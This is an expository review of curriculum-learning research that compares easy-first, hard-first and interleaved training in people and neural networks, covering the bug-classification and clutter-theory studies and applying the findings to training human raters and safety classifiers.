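This result is compatible with transfer along a continuum, because neither group had an easy-first schedule. One group had feedback only on hard patterns and the other only on easy ones. Lawrence's rats, by contrast, practised the easy discrimination first and then the hard one. Garcia and colleagues cite earlier work in which starting with easy trials helped people learn a harder task.

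The hard-practice group also had the advantage of being tested on the patterns it had practised. To check whether this mattered, Garcia and colleagues had five people practise at 40° and 50°, closer to the boundary than the test patterns. Like the first hard-practice group, these people improved within each day, whereas people with easy practice improved mainly from one day to the next. This supports a difference in the time course of learning. It is weak evidence that hard practice produces larger gains on unpractised patterns, because Garcia and colleagues tested only five people and did not report how their total gain compared with the easy group's.

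### Whether the gains transfer

People who learn to spot a line tilted slightly to the left may get no better at spotting lines tilted to the right. Psychologists call this specificity, and in 1997 Ahissar and Hochstein linked it to the difficulty of the training. Their participants searched for a line whose tilt differed from that of the lines around it. Learning on easy displays transferred almost completely to new orientations, while learning on difficult displays transferred much less. Garcia and colleagues note that easy training also seems to transfer better to other parts of the visual field.

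The difference could also come from the precision that the transfer test demands. Telling apart two nearly identical tilts takes more precision than telling apart two very different ones, and learning may transfer poorly to any new task that demands such precision, however the person trained. Both explanations predict the same result if people who trained on easy displays take an easy transfer test and people who trained on hard displays take a hard one. To separate the explanations, an experiment must give everyone the same easy and hard transfer tests.

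Ahissar and Hochstein also found that one easy trial with the target and one without it were enough to help people learn the difficult search. They called this the Eureka effect. Few people learned the search without easy trials. The easy stage of a curriculum can therefore be very short, at least when its main purpose is to show the learner what to look for.

### Attention or a changed representation

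The Eureka effect fits the oldest explanation of transfer along a continuum, which is that easy examples draw attention to the relevant dimension. A listener who hears tones of 1000 and 1005 Hz may not know whether pitch, loudness or duration matters. Tones of 1000 and 1300 Hz make it obvious that pitch matters, so the listener can concentrate on pitch when the difference shrinks.

Reversal experiments support this explanation. In a 1970 experiment described by Edmunds and colleagues, Mackintosh and Little trained pigeons on an easy discrimination, then swapped the correct responses when they introduced the hard one. The easy training still helped, even though the pigeons had to unlearn the responses, so the benefit must have come from something else, such as knowing which dimension to attend to.

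The rival explanation is that practice gradually changes how the brain represents the items, or how strongly parts of those representations are linked to each response. Two similar sounds activate mostly the same elements of the representation. If the listener hears only similar sounds, these shared elements are active whichever answer is correct, so learning is slow. Very different sounds share few elements, so the links form quickly. When similar sounds are introduced later, the few elements that distinguish them are already linked more strongly to the correct answer.

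In another version, the representations move apart. Saksida's neural-network model of learning contains a map on which similar items compete for the same place, and starting with very different items separates the regions before similar items are introduced. This change would also persist if the responses were reversed, so the pigeon experiment doesn't show which version is right.

Pashler and Mozer (2013) provided some of the best evidence that fading, which starts with easy examples and gradually introduces harder ones, works by directing attention to the relevant feature. In one of their tasks, people sorted drawings of face-like creatures that varied in eye size, brightness, the presence of a nose and horn height. Only horn height mattered, but participants weren't told this. Fading helped most in this task. It helped only when other varying features obscured the relevant one, and the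 benefit disappeared when Pashler and Mozer told people beforehand which feature to use. If this were true of every task, teachers could name the relevant feature instead of starting with easy examples.

Wisniewski and colleagues designed a test in which attention to the relevant dimension couldn't explain the result. Their listeners judged whether a series of rising sweeps was fast or slow. Some sounds were low (300–600 Hz) and others high (3000–6000 Hz), and the boundary between fast and slow was the same in both ranges. Each listener had fading in one range and constantly hard practice in the other, with the two mixed in every block. Half the listeners had fading in the low range and half in the high.

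The 20 listeners in the analysis did better in the range where they had trained with fading (p = 0.043, a difference of about half a standard deviation). They did so even though they had practised the tested difference, 8.4 against 9.4 octaves per second, on only 24 trials in that range, compared with 96 in the other. The instructions, response keys and on-screen question all indicated that speed mattered. If fading worked only by drawing attention to speed, it should have helped equally in both ranges.

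A second experiment tested 18 experienced listeners the day after training. It used a different task, in which they heard two sounds and said which was faster, and included shorter series of sweeps that they hadn't practised. Listeners again did better on the range they had trained on with fading (p = 0.013). This second result matters because the first was only just significant.

Attention could still explain this result if listeners learned to attend to speed more closely in the range where they had early success, but that is narrower than the original claim, which was about attention to a whole dimension. Brain studies also suggest that attention isn't the only cause. One electrical response to the trained sounds grew more after fading than after constantly hard practice, even though the listeners were reading and had been told to ignore the sounds. In barn owls that wore prisms, the neurons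 that locate sounds adjusted more when the prisms shifted the view in small steps than all at once.

The two sets of results are easier to reconcile than the two theories, because the participants had different things to learn. Pashler and Mozer's participants could see how tall the horns were but had to find out that horns mattered, whereas Wisniewski and colleagues' listeners knew that speed mattered but had to become better at hearing it. Fading seems to help with both problems, but telling people which feature matters solves only the first. Wisniewski and colleagues tested only one property of sound, so it is still uncertain how far their result extends to vision, let alone to reading.

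### Skin lesions and mammograms

Dermatologists commonly learn to recognise melanoma from five features: asymmetry, an irregular border, varied colour, a diameter above 6 mm and change over time. Roads and colleagues report that training programmes based on these features have been largely ineffective. Harmless lesions can have several of the features, and early melanomas may have few. Even experts often disagree about whether a border is irregular or a colour is varied.

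To build a curriculum for such images, Roads and colleagues first needed a scoring function. Using 120 images of melanomas and 117 of benign lesions, they asked 112 novices to compare one lesion with eight others and choose the two that looked most like it. From these choices they computed a similarity $s$ between every pair of lesions. A lesion's Ease score is the share of its total similarity that comes from its own category:

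$$\text{Ease} = \frac{\sum s(\text{lesion, others in its category})}{\sum s(\text{lesion, all others})}.$$

If a melanoma's similarities to the other melanomas add up to 6 and its similarities to benign lesions add up to 4, its score is 0.6. Because the two categories are nearly equal in size, a lesion that scores about 0.5 is near the boundary. A lesion that scores below 0.5 looks more like the wrong category. A hard-first schedule based on this score therefore shows misleading lesions before near-boundary ones, as sorting by loss does.

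Unlike measuring how often trainees get each image wrong, this method doesn't require the novices to learn any diagnoses. Each novice can therefore contribute only a few judgements, and those judgements remain usable when someone adds images to the collection.

Roads and colleagues then compared easy-first and hard-first schedules for teaching melanoma diagnosis. Despite the paper's title, they found no direct evidence that either was better. Results with mammograms are more encouraging. Like Edmunds and colleagues, they cite a 2014 study by Hornsby and Love as showing an advantage for easy training with these images. Together, these results suggest that easy-first training can help with medical images, but that a teacher can't count on it for a new set of categories.

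### Training people who label borderline cases

None of these experiments taught people to label requests or compare a chatbot's answers, so applying them to rater training means extrapolating. Judging a request also depends more on knowing a policy than on fine perception. Pashler and Mozer's result is therefore the most relevant, and the team should begin by telling raters which features matter. Political-science coders, for example, agreed far more when they had clearer rules. The melanoma programmes show the limits of this approach, since raters who have only a list of features don't know how to weigh them when they conflict.

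Fading can supply the missing examples. For a policy on threats, raters could start with a letter that thanks a landlord and one that threatens to burn down his house. They could then read a letter warning that the tenant will call the council, paired with one mentioning that the tenant knows where the landlord's children go to school. Both of these letters are warnings and neither mentions violence, but each can still have a definite label under the policy. Raters who have already seen the clear pair know that the question is whether the writer is intimidating someone.

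The stage with clear examples should be short. Thirty trials were enough for Lawrence's rats, and two were enough for many of Ahissar and Hochstein's participants. A long run of easy examples could also reward a shortcut, such as flagging every letter that contains the word "warning". Spiering and Ashby explained their result by proposing that people cling to simple rules that work far from the boundary. Their experiment no longer gives good reason to start with the hardest cases, but including a few early counterexamples to the obvious shortcut takes little time.

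After that, most practice should be on close cases, because those are what the raters will judge, and because people in Garcia and colleagues' study improved most on the difficulty they had practised with feedback. Some clear cases should remain in the mix. *Discrimination sensitivity of visual shapes sharpens in autistic adults* describes a schedule like this for teaching people to sort shapes. In its second block of 150 trials, 60% of the items were near the category boundary and 40% were typical of their category. In the third block, the split was 80 to 20.

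Feedback on close cases needs a reliable answer key. In the perceptual experiments, the key was correct by construction, even for items that people could hardly tell apart, but a borderline request may have no correct answer. If experts split three to two on a request and the key gives only the majority's label, a trainee who agrees with the other two experts is marked wrong. Trainees may then learn to guess the key, and their later agreement with one another would hide a real dispute. The team should give right-or-wrong feedback on cases that the policy settles, and show trainees the experts' votes and reasons on the others.

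Each policy area probably needs its own sequence. Wisniewski and colleagues' listeners did better in the frequency range where they had trained with fading, although the same rule applied in both ranges. Similarly, raters who have worked through close cases about threats may still need close cases about fraud. The team can check this by testing raters on an area they haven't practised. The test should take place on a later day, give no feedback and contain the same mixture of clear and close cases for all raters, whatever their training order.

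The test should also identify raters who score far below chance. On comparisons of two answers, a rater who gets 10% right has probably understood the task but reversed the buttons or the rating scale. One such rater can greatly increase a small panel's error rate. If three raters are each right 90% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority vote is wrong on about 3% of items. If one of them has reversed the buttons, the majority vote is wrong on about 17%.

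## Where people and networks differ

Easy-first training has helped people in many experiments, while networks usually learn as well from shuffled training. But the people were judging tones, tilted lines and skin lesions, and the networks were sorting photographs or tweets, so the tasks might explain the difference. Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave people and networks the same task in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*. They trained 207 people and 207 small neural networks, and each network received the same sequence of 240 trials as one of the people.

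### One rule and two exceptions

Participants sorted cartoon bugs into good and bad, with feedback after every answer. The bugs varied in wings, body pattern and antennae, with two versions of each, so there were eight different bugs. A single feature, such as the wings, gave the right answer for six of them. The other two, which shared a body pattern and a type of antennae, had the opposite label to the one that feature predicted. No weighted sum of the three features can classify all eight correctly, because changing the wings would have to move the score one way for six bugs and the other way for two.

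Every group had 180 trials with rule-following bugs and 60 with exceptions, so each bug appeared 30 times. The groups differed only in when the exceptions appeared. After training, everyone classified each bug twice without feedback, and the researchers worked out which strategy best matched each person's 16 answers. In the table, "full solution" means following the rule and getting the exceptions right.

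| Order | Exceptions in each block of 48 trials | People, full solution | Networks, full solution | People, rule only | Networks, rule only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple-first | 0, 6, 12, 18, 24 | 65.3% | 51.4% | 22.2% | 19.4% |
| Mixed | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 44.4% | 41.3% | 30.2% | 39.7% |
| Complex-first | 24, 18, 12, 6, 0 | 19.4% | 29.2% | 56.9% | 58.3% |

People in the simple-first group were 21 percentage points more likely to reach the full solution than those in the mixed group (95% interval 4 to 36 points). For the networks, the gap was 10 points, which could be chance in groups of this size. The networks' average accuracy on the exceptions, a more sensitive measure, rose by a clear 7.1 points.

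The groups also finished on different material. Half of the last 48 trials were exceptions in the simple-first order, and none were in the complex-first order. To see how much this mattered, Rubruck and colleagues retrained the networks with an extra final block that had the same mixture for every group. The complex-first networks then did as well on the exceptions as the mixed ones, so their earlier deficit came from what they saw last. The simple-first advantage shrank from 6.3 points to 4.0. The people had no such block, so the 19.4% in the complex-first group may largely reflect forgetting.

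Without the extra block, the simple-first networks gained accuracy on the exceptions but lost 2.4 points on rule-following bugs. There are three rule-following bugs for every exception, so the gain and loss cancelled out, and accuracy over all eight bugs didn't change. With the extra block, the simple-first networks no longer lost accuracy on rule-following bugs and finished about 0.9 points ahead overall. People in the simple-first group did better on both kinds of bug.

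People and networks resemble each other partly because the researchers chose the networks' learning rate and noise to match the human learning curves. The researchers also compared how common each strategy was among people and networks. The average difference was 9 percentage points when both had trained in the same order, and 12 points when the researchers assigned networks to the groups at random. Most of the match therefore comes from the task itself, and only a little from the training order.

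### The compression account

People and networks both show a simplicity bias, a tendency to learn a simple rule that covers most of the data before anything more complicated. In the first block of the mixed order, people got 44% of the exceptions right, worse than guessing, because many applied the rule to them.

In networks with this bias, the hidden layer after one block placed all eight bugs almost on a single line from bad to good, with the exceptions at the wrong ends. It hardly represented the two features that distinguish the exceptions. Rubruck and colleagues call this compression and propose that a curriculum helps by restoring those features.

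Lost features are hard to recover by gradient descent. In a network that multiplies its input by one weight, $a$, and then by another, $b$, training changes the product $ab$ at a rate proportional to $a^2+b^2$. This sum is 2 when both weights are 1 and 0.0002 when both are 0.01, so a feature whose weights have stayed that small is initially 10,000 times slower to learn than one the network already uses.

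The researchers measured compression with the participation ratio,

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where each $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the hidden layer's activity along one of its principal directions. The ratio is 1 if all the variance lies along one direction and 3 if it is spread equally over three. The simple-first networks ended at 2.37 and the mixed ones at 2.27. This is a small difference, but the extra spread lay along the direction that separates the two exceptions, and networks with higher ratios generally classified the exceptions better (a correlation of 0.70).

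Part of the human result could simply reflect incentives. In the last block of the simple-first order, the rule alone is right on half the trials, no better than guessing, whereas in the mixed order it is still right on 75%. People earned a bonus for each correct answer, so those in the simple-first order had a good reason to look for something better than the rule.

### Testing the account with pretraining

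If curricula work by undoing compression, they should help most when a learner starts with a compressed representation. Rubruck and colleagues tested this with another 1,027 people and a matching network for each. Before the main task, everyone practised on bugs of a different colour. One group could answer using a single feature, while the other had to combine two. For example, a bug with round wings might be good if its body had a heart pattern but bad if it had stripes.

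The pretraining changed the networks as intended, with a participation ratio of 1.09 after the one-feature task and 2.93 after the two-feature task. The simple-first order then raised accuracy on the exceptions by 5.1 points in the networks pretrained on the one-feature task and by 1.8 points in those pretrained on the two-feature task. The researchers fitted only two new quantities to these people's data, both rates of random responding, so this is a better test of the model than the first experiment.

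People showed the same pattern. By the last training block, the simple-first order had raised the share of people using the full solution from 42% to 79% after one-feature pretraining, and from 51% to 73% after two-feature pretraining. On the final test, the benefit for the exceptions differed significantly between the two pretraining groups, though not overwhelmingly (p = 0.020). Among people with one-feature pretraining, those whose reaction times showed the most selective attention to that feature later gained the most from the curriculum.

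The compression account is weakest in explaining a control in which the researchers froze the networks' hidden layers so that pretraining couldn't compress them. The type of pretraining then made no difference, as the account predicts. But the simple-first order still raised accuracy on the exceptions by 11 points, more than in the ordinary networks, even though the frozen networks had no compression to undo. The control therefore supports compression as the reason pretraining matters, but the benefit of the simple-first order may have other causes. One candidate is recency, because this control had no balanced final block.

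### Exceptions and near-boundary examples

The exceptions have certain labels and features that are easy to see, so they are not near-boundary examples in the sense of having a small margin or ambiguous features. The size of the smallest edit that changes a bug's class doesn't distinguish them either, because changing one feature can do this for any bug. An exception resembles the request about killing a Python process, which a safety classifier gets confidently wrong because a simple rule covers most requests containing "kill". The study is better evidence about correcting such mistakes than about teaching fine distinctions.

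Two other comparisons come closer to near-boundary training. In *Curriculum Learning in Humans and Neural Networks*, Strittmatter, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues trained a simple network on a single perceptual decision task, then tested whether people behaved the same way. Gradually raising the difficulty worked better than keeping it fixed, and people and the network behaved in qualitatively similar ways. In *The curriculum effect in visual learning*, easy-to-hard training also helped both people and a network model generalise. In an earlier version of that work, *Easing into learning*, Volk, Pack and Bakhtiari (2024) attribute the effect to the first stage of training, which sets how many dimensions of its representation the network uses for its decisions.

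The bug networks also differed from the classifiers that companies train. They had 32 hidden units, very small initial weights, and noise added to every hidden unit, and they were trained in one pass through a sequence of 240 trials. The researchers say they chose the noise partly because theory predicts curriculum effects in that regime, but the benefit doesn't seem to depend on it. They tried 35 combinations of learning rate and noise, including no noise, and the simple-first order helped the networks with exceptions in 34 of them.

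### A theory of clutter

*An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* (Saglietti, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe, 2021) studies a different reason that order might matter. In its model, adapted from Bengio and colleagues' 2009 paper, a teacher perceptron labels the examples and a student perceptron learns from them. The teacher uses only some of the input features (half, in most of the analysis), and the student has to discover which.

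An example is easy if its irrelevant features vary little. A bare question to a chatbot would be easy, and the same question in the middle of a long pasted email would be hard. The relevant features have the same distribution in easy and hard examples, so both are equally far from the teacher's boundary on average. This is another kind of difficulty that a margin under the true rule would not measure.

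Suppose the student's relevant weights already point in exactly the right direction. Let $k$ be the total squared size of its irrelevant weights divided by that of its relevant ones, and let $\Delta$ be the variance of the irrelevant features. The theory's formula for accuracy then reduces to

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+k\Delta}}.$$

The student is always right when $\Delta = 0$. When $\Delta = 1$, it is right 75% of the time if $k = 1$ and 90% of the time if $k = 0.1$. The student has to keep its irrelevant weights small to do well on cluttered examples.

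Easy-first order helps with this in online learning, where the student sees each example once. Each weight changes in proportion to the feature it multiplies, so examples whose irrelevant features are all zero change only the relevant weights, apart from any weight decay. By the time the student sees the cluttered examples, it makes smaller errors, so each example adds less noise to the irrelevant weights.

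Small initial weights matter for the same reason. Clean examples do little to reduce irrelevant weights that start out large. Saglietti and colleagues found that with large initial weights, easy-first order helped only during the easy phase, and hard-first order could do better by the end of training. With all settings tuned for the best final accuracy, easy-first order beat shuffled training across the range of dataset sizes they examined, but it mainly made learning faster and improved final accuracy only modestly.

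In batch learning, where the student trains on each stage until it converges, even that benefit disappears. Their loss has a single minimum, so the student reaches the same weights after the last stage wherever it started, and the earlier stages leave no trace. To preserve them, the researchers added a penalty to the second stage,

$$\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\lVert W_2 - W_1\rVert^2,$$

which pulls the new weights $W_2$ towards the weights $W_1$ learned in the first. With the best value of $\gamma$, easy-first order nearly always came first, hard-first second and shuffled training last. Because hard-first order also beat shuffling, part of the gain must come from separating clean examples from cluttered ones, whichever come first. The gain was largest when few features were relevant. When more than half were, splitting the data into stages could do more harm than good.

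In another test, on CIFAR-10 images, each input had a picture to classify on the left and a distracting picture on the right, which was fainter in the easy examples. Training on easy examples first, with the penalty, improved a one-layer network's accuracy on the hard examples, particularly when much of the data was easy.

Easy examples play nearly opposite early roles in the two accounts. In the clutter theory, they teach the learner which features to ignore. In the bug task, they teach it to ignore two features it will need later, and the benefit comes from recovering them. A real collection of requests could have both problems, with plenty of irrelevant wording and a few phrases that matter only in unusual cases.

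### Repetition, memory and forgetting

The number of passes through the data may explain much of the gap between the older human and network experiments. A person in a laboratory has one session, while an image network may go through its data a hundred times. Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur found that on correctly labelled images, easy-first order helped networks only when training lasted a few passes, which fits the theory's contrast between online and batch learning. People might also lose the benefit with enough practice, but that is still a conjecture. *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* describes a theory that the brain learns by replaying its experiences in mixed order. If so, a person may also get more than one pass through the material.

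A curriculum can have a lasting effect only if the learner retains something from its early stages. Networks trained on one task and then another often forget the first, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In the bug task, the networks got worse at classifying rule-following bugs, but people in the simple-first group did not. Heffernan, Schlichting and Mack (2021), in *Learning exceptions to the rule in human and model via hippocampal encoding*, likewise found that people classified exceptions better when they saw them later. They reproduced the result with a model of the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. Such a memory system could plausibly help people benefit more from a curriculum, but Rubruck and colleagues didn't add one to their networks to test this.

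People also forget in ways that resemble networks. *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference* (Holton, Braun and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which people and matching networks learned where imaginary plants grow on a circular dial in summer and winter. Each plant's summer and winter positions were a fixed angle apart. Both people and networks learned the angle for one set of plants, practised on a second set, and then returned to the first. Depending on the group, the second set's angle was the same as the first's or differed from it by 30° or 180°.

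When the two angles differed by 30°, the networks completely lost the original rule and applied the second angle to the first plants. They kept the original rule when the angles differed by 180°. People showed the same pattern less strongly. In the 30° group, 47.5% of those who had learned the second task used the wrong angle when they returned to the first plants. These people were better than the others at applying the rule to a plant whose winter position they had never seen (81% accuracy against 69%), but worse at remembering where individual plants grew in summer (60% against 67%). Networks behaved more like this group when their initial weights were small and more like the others when they were large. The measured difference in forgetting between people and networks is therefore one of degree, and it varies a lot from person to person.

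### Attention, rules and noise

People and networks can both stop using a feature that seems irrelevant. Rubruck and colleagues cite experiments in which people who had learned that colour didn't matter failed to notice for hundreds of trials that it had begun to predict the answer perfectly. The evidence about what happens inside the learner is more direct for networks, because researchers can read a network's hidden layer, whereas in these experiments they inferred people's attention from reaction times.

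A clearer difference is that people can be told which feature to use. When Pashler and Mozer told their participants, fading no longer helped. A network trained from scratch can't be given this instruction, so it has to learn what to ignore from its examples.

People also look for rules they can state, as Edmunds and colleagues' participants did when they described how they sorted their patches. This habit may not explain the simplicity bias, because the bug networks moved from the rule to the exceptions in much the same way without testing explicit hypotheses. Rule-like answers alone are therefore weak evidence that someone was deliberately looking for a rule.

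Internal noise is the least certain difference between people and networks. A standard classifier always gives the same request the same score, while a person's answer may vary. Rubruck and colleagues modelled this variation by adding noise to the hidden layer and replacing 30% of the networks' responses with coin flips. They chose the noise level and the replacement rate to make the networks' accuracy match people's, and measured neither in people. Lapses in concentration and noisy perception could produce the same data.

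### Prior knowledge

Adults come to an experiment with decades of experience, while most of the networks here started from random weights. The pretraining experiment is direct evidence that experience changes how much a curriculum helps. Rubruck and colleagues also cite a study in which delaying the exceptions helped adults but not children. They suggest this is because adults have more to unlearn, but that is a conjecture, since children differ from adults in many other ways.

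More network capacity can also make a curriculum unnecessary. In *Tilting the Odds at the Lottery*, Sarao Mannelli, Ivashynka and colleagues (2024) analysed a two-layer network on a task with a few relevant features among many irrelevant ones. A curriculum could make up for unlucky initial weights, but so could adding hidden units, because some of them were then likely to start with useful weights. With enough units, the curriculum's effect vanished. Safety classifiers built on language models have far more units than they need for most distinctions, and they already have broad representations from pretraining. Both theories therefore predict that ordering the training data will help these classifiers only a little, although neither has been tested on such models.

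### Blocked and interleaved practice

Blocked practice presents all the examples of one kind before moving to the next, while interleaved practice mixes them. This choice is separate from easy-first order, since the blocks can be equally difficult. Flesch, Nagy and colleagues (2022), in *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating*, write that people learn several tasks in succession with little interference and do worse when the tasks are mixed, whereas standard deep networks suffer interference when tasks come in succession and do better when they are mixed. *Blocked training facilitates learning of multiple schemas* reports that a recurrent network also suffered catastrophic interference after alternating blocks of 40 sequences from two sources.

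But people don't always learn better from blocks. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2025) discusses an experiment in which people sorted items that varied on two dimensions. When one dimension determined the category, people learned about half a standard deviation better if they saw one category first and then the other. When both dimensions mattered and no simple rule was available, they learned about a third of a standard deviation better with the categories mixed.

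A network that Russin and colleagues trained from scratch did better with mixed examples on both rule-based tasks and others, because with blocks it forgot the first category while learning the second. This measured difference from people depends on the network's design and training. The researchers also gave a network extensive practice on small categorisation tasks, so that it could learn a new one from examples in its input without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning. When they let this network update its weights as well, it showed both human effects. Blocks helped on the rule-based tasks, which it could solve in context. It made more errors on the other tasks, so its weights changed more and mixing helped.

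The blocking advantage was partly built in, because the practice tasks were blocked and rule-based. Flesch and colleagues produced a blocking advantage differently, by making the signal that identifies the current task change slowly and by keeping the hidden activity for different tasks separate. These models show that a network can benefit from blocking as people do, but they don't show that the reason is the same.

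Some teaching orders work well for both people and ordinary networks. In *Learning to Learn*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2022) taught people and several learning algorithms new object classes one at a time, with a single pass through the images. The class orders that worked best for people were highly correlated with those that worked best for the algorithms.

### Large pretrained models

Evidence suggests that a large language model resembles one kind of learner when it learns in context and another when fine-tuning changes its weights. Russin and colleagues tested Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, both now several generations old, on a task in which an animal's colour gave one coordinate on a grid and its species gave the other. The prompt contained 9 of the 25 combinations, and the models had to work out the rest. In the human version, 47 of 58 people succeeded after blocked examples and 36 of 60 after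 mixed ones. Both language models also did better with blocked examples, and both did poorly when the researchers rotated the grid so that neither feature gave a coordinate by itself.

The closest evidence for fine-tuning comes from Feng and colleagues' experiments with BERT and RoBERTa. Sorting the training examples worked no better than shuffling them, as in most image networks. Those models are small, and researchers have yet to test a current language model and a group of people on the same near-boundary curriculum.

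One reason an easy first stage might add little in fine-tuning is that a pretrained model would learn little from easy examples it already gets right. Russin and colleagues' results with smaller networks suggest this. When those networks could work out the answers from context, they made fewer errors, so their weights changed less and they retained less once the context was gone.
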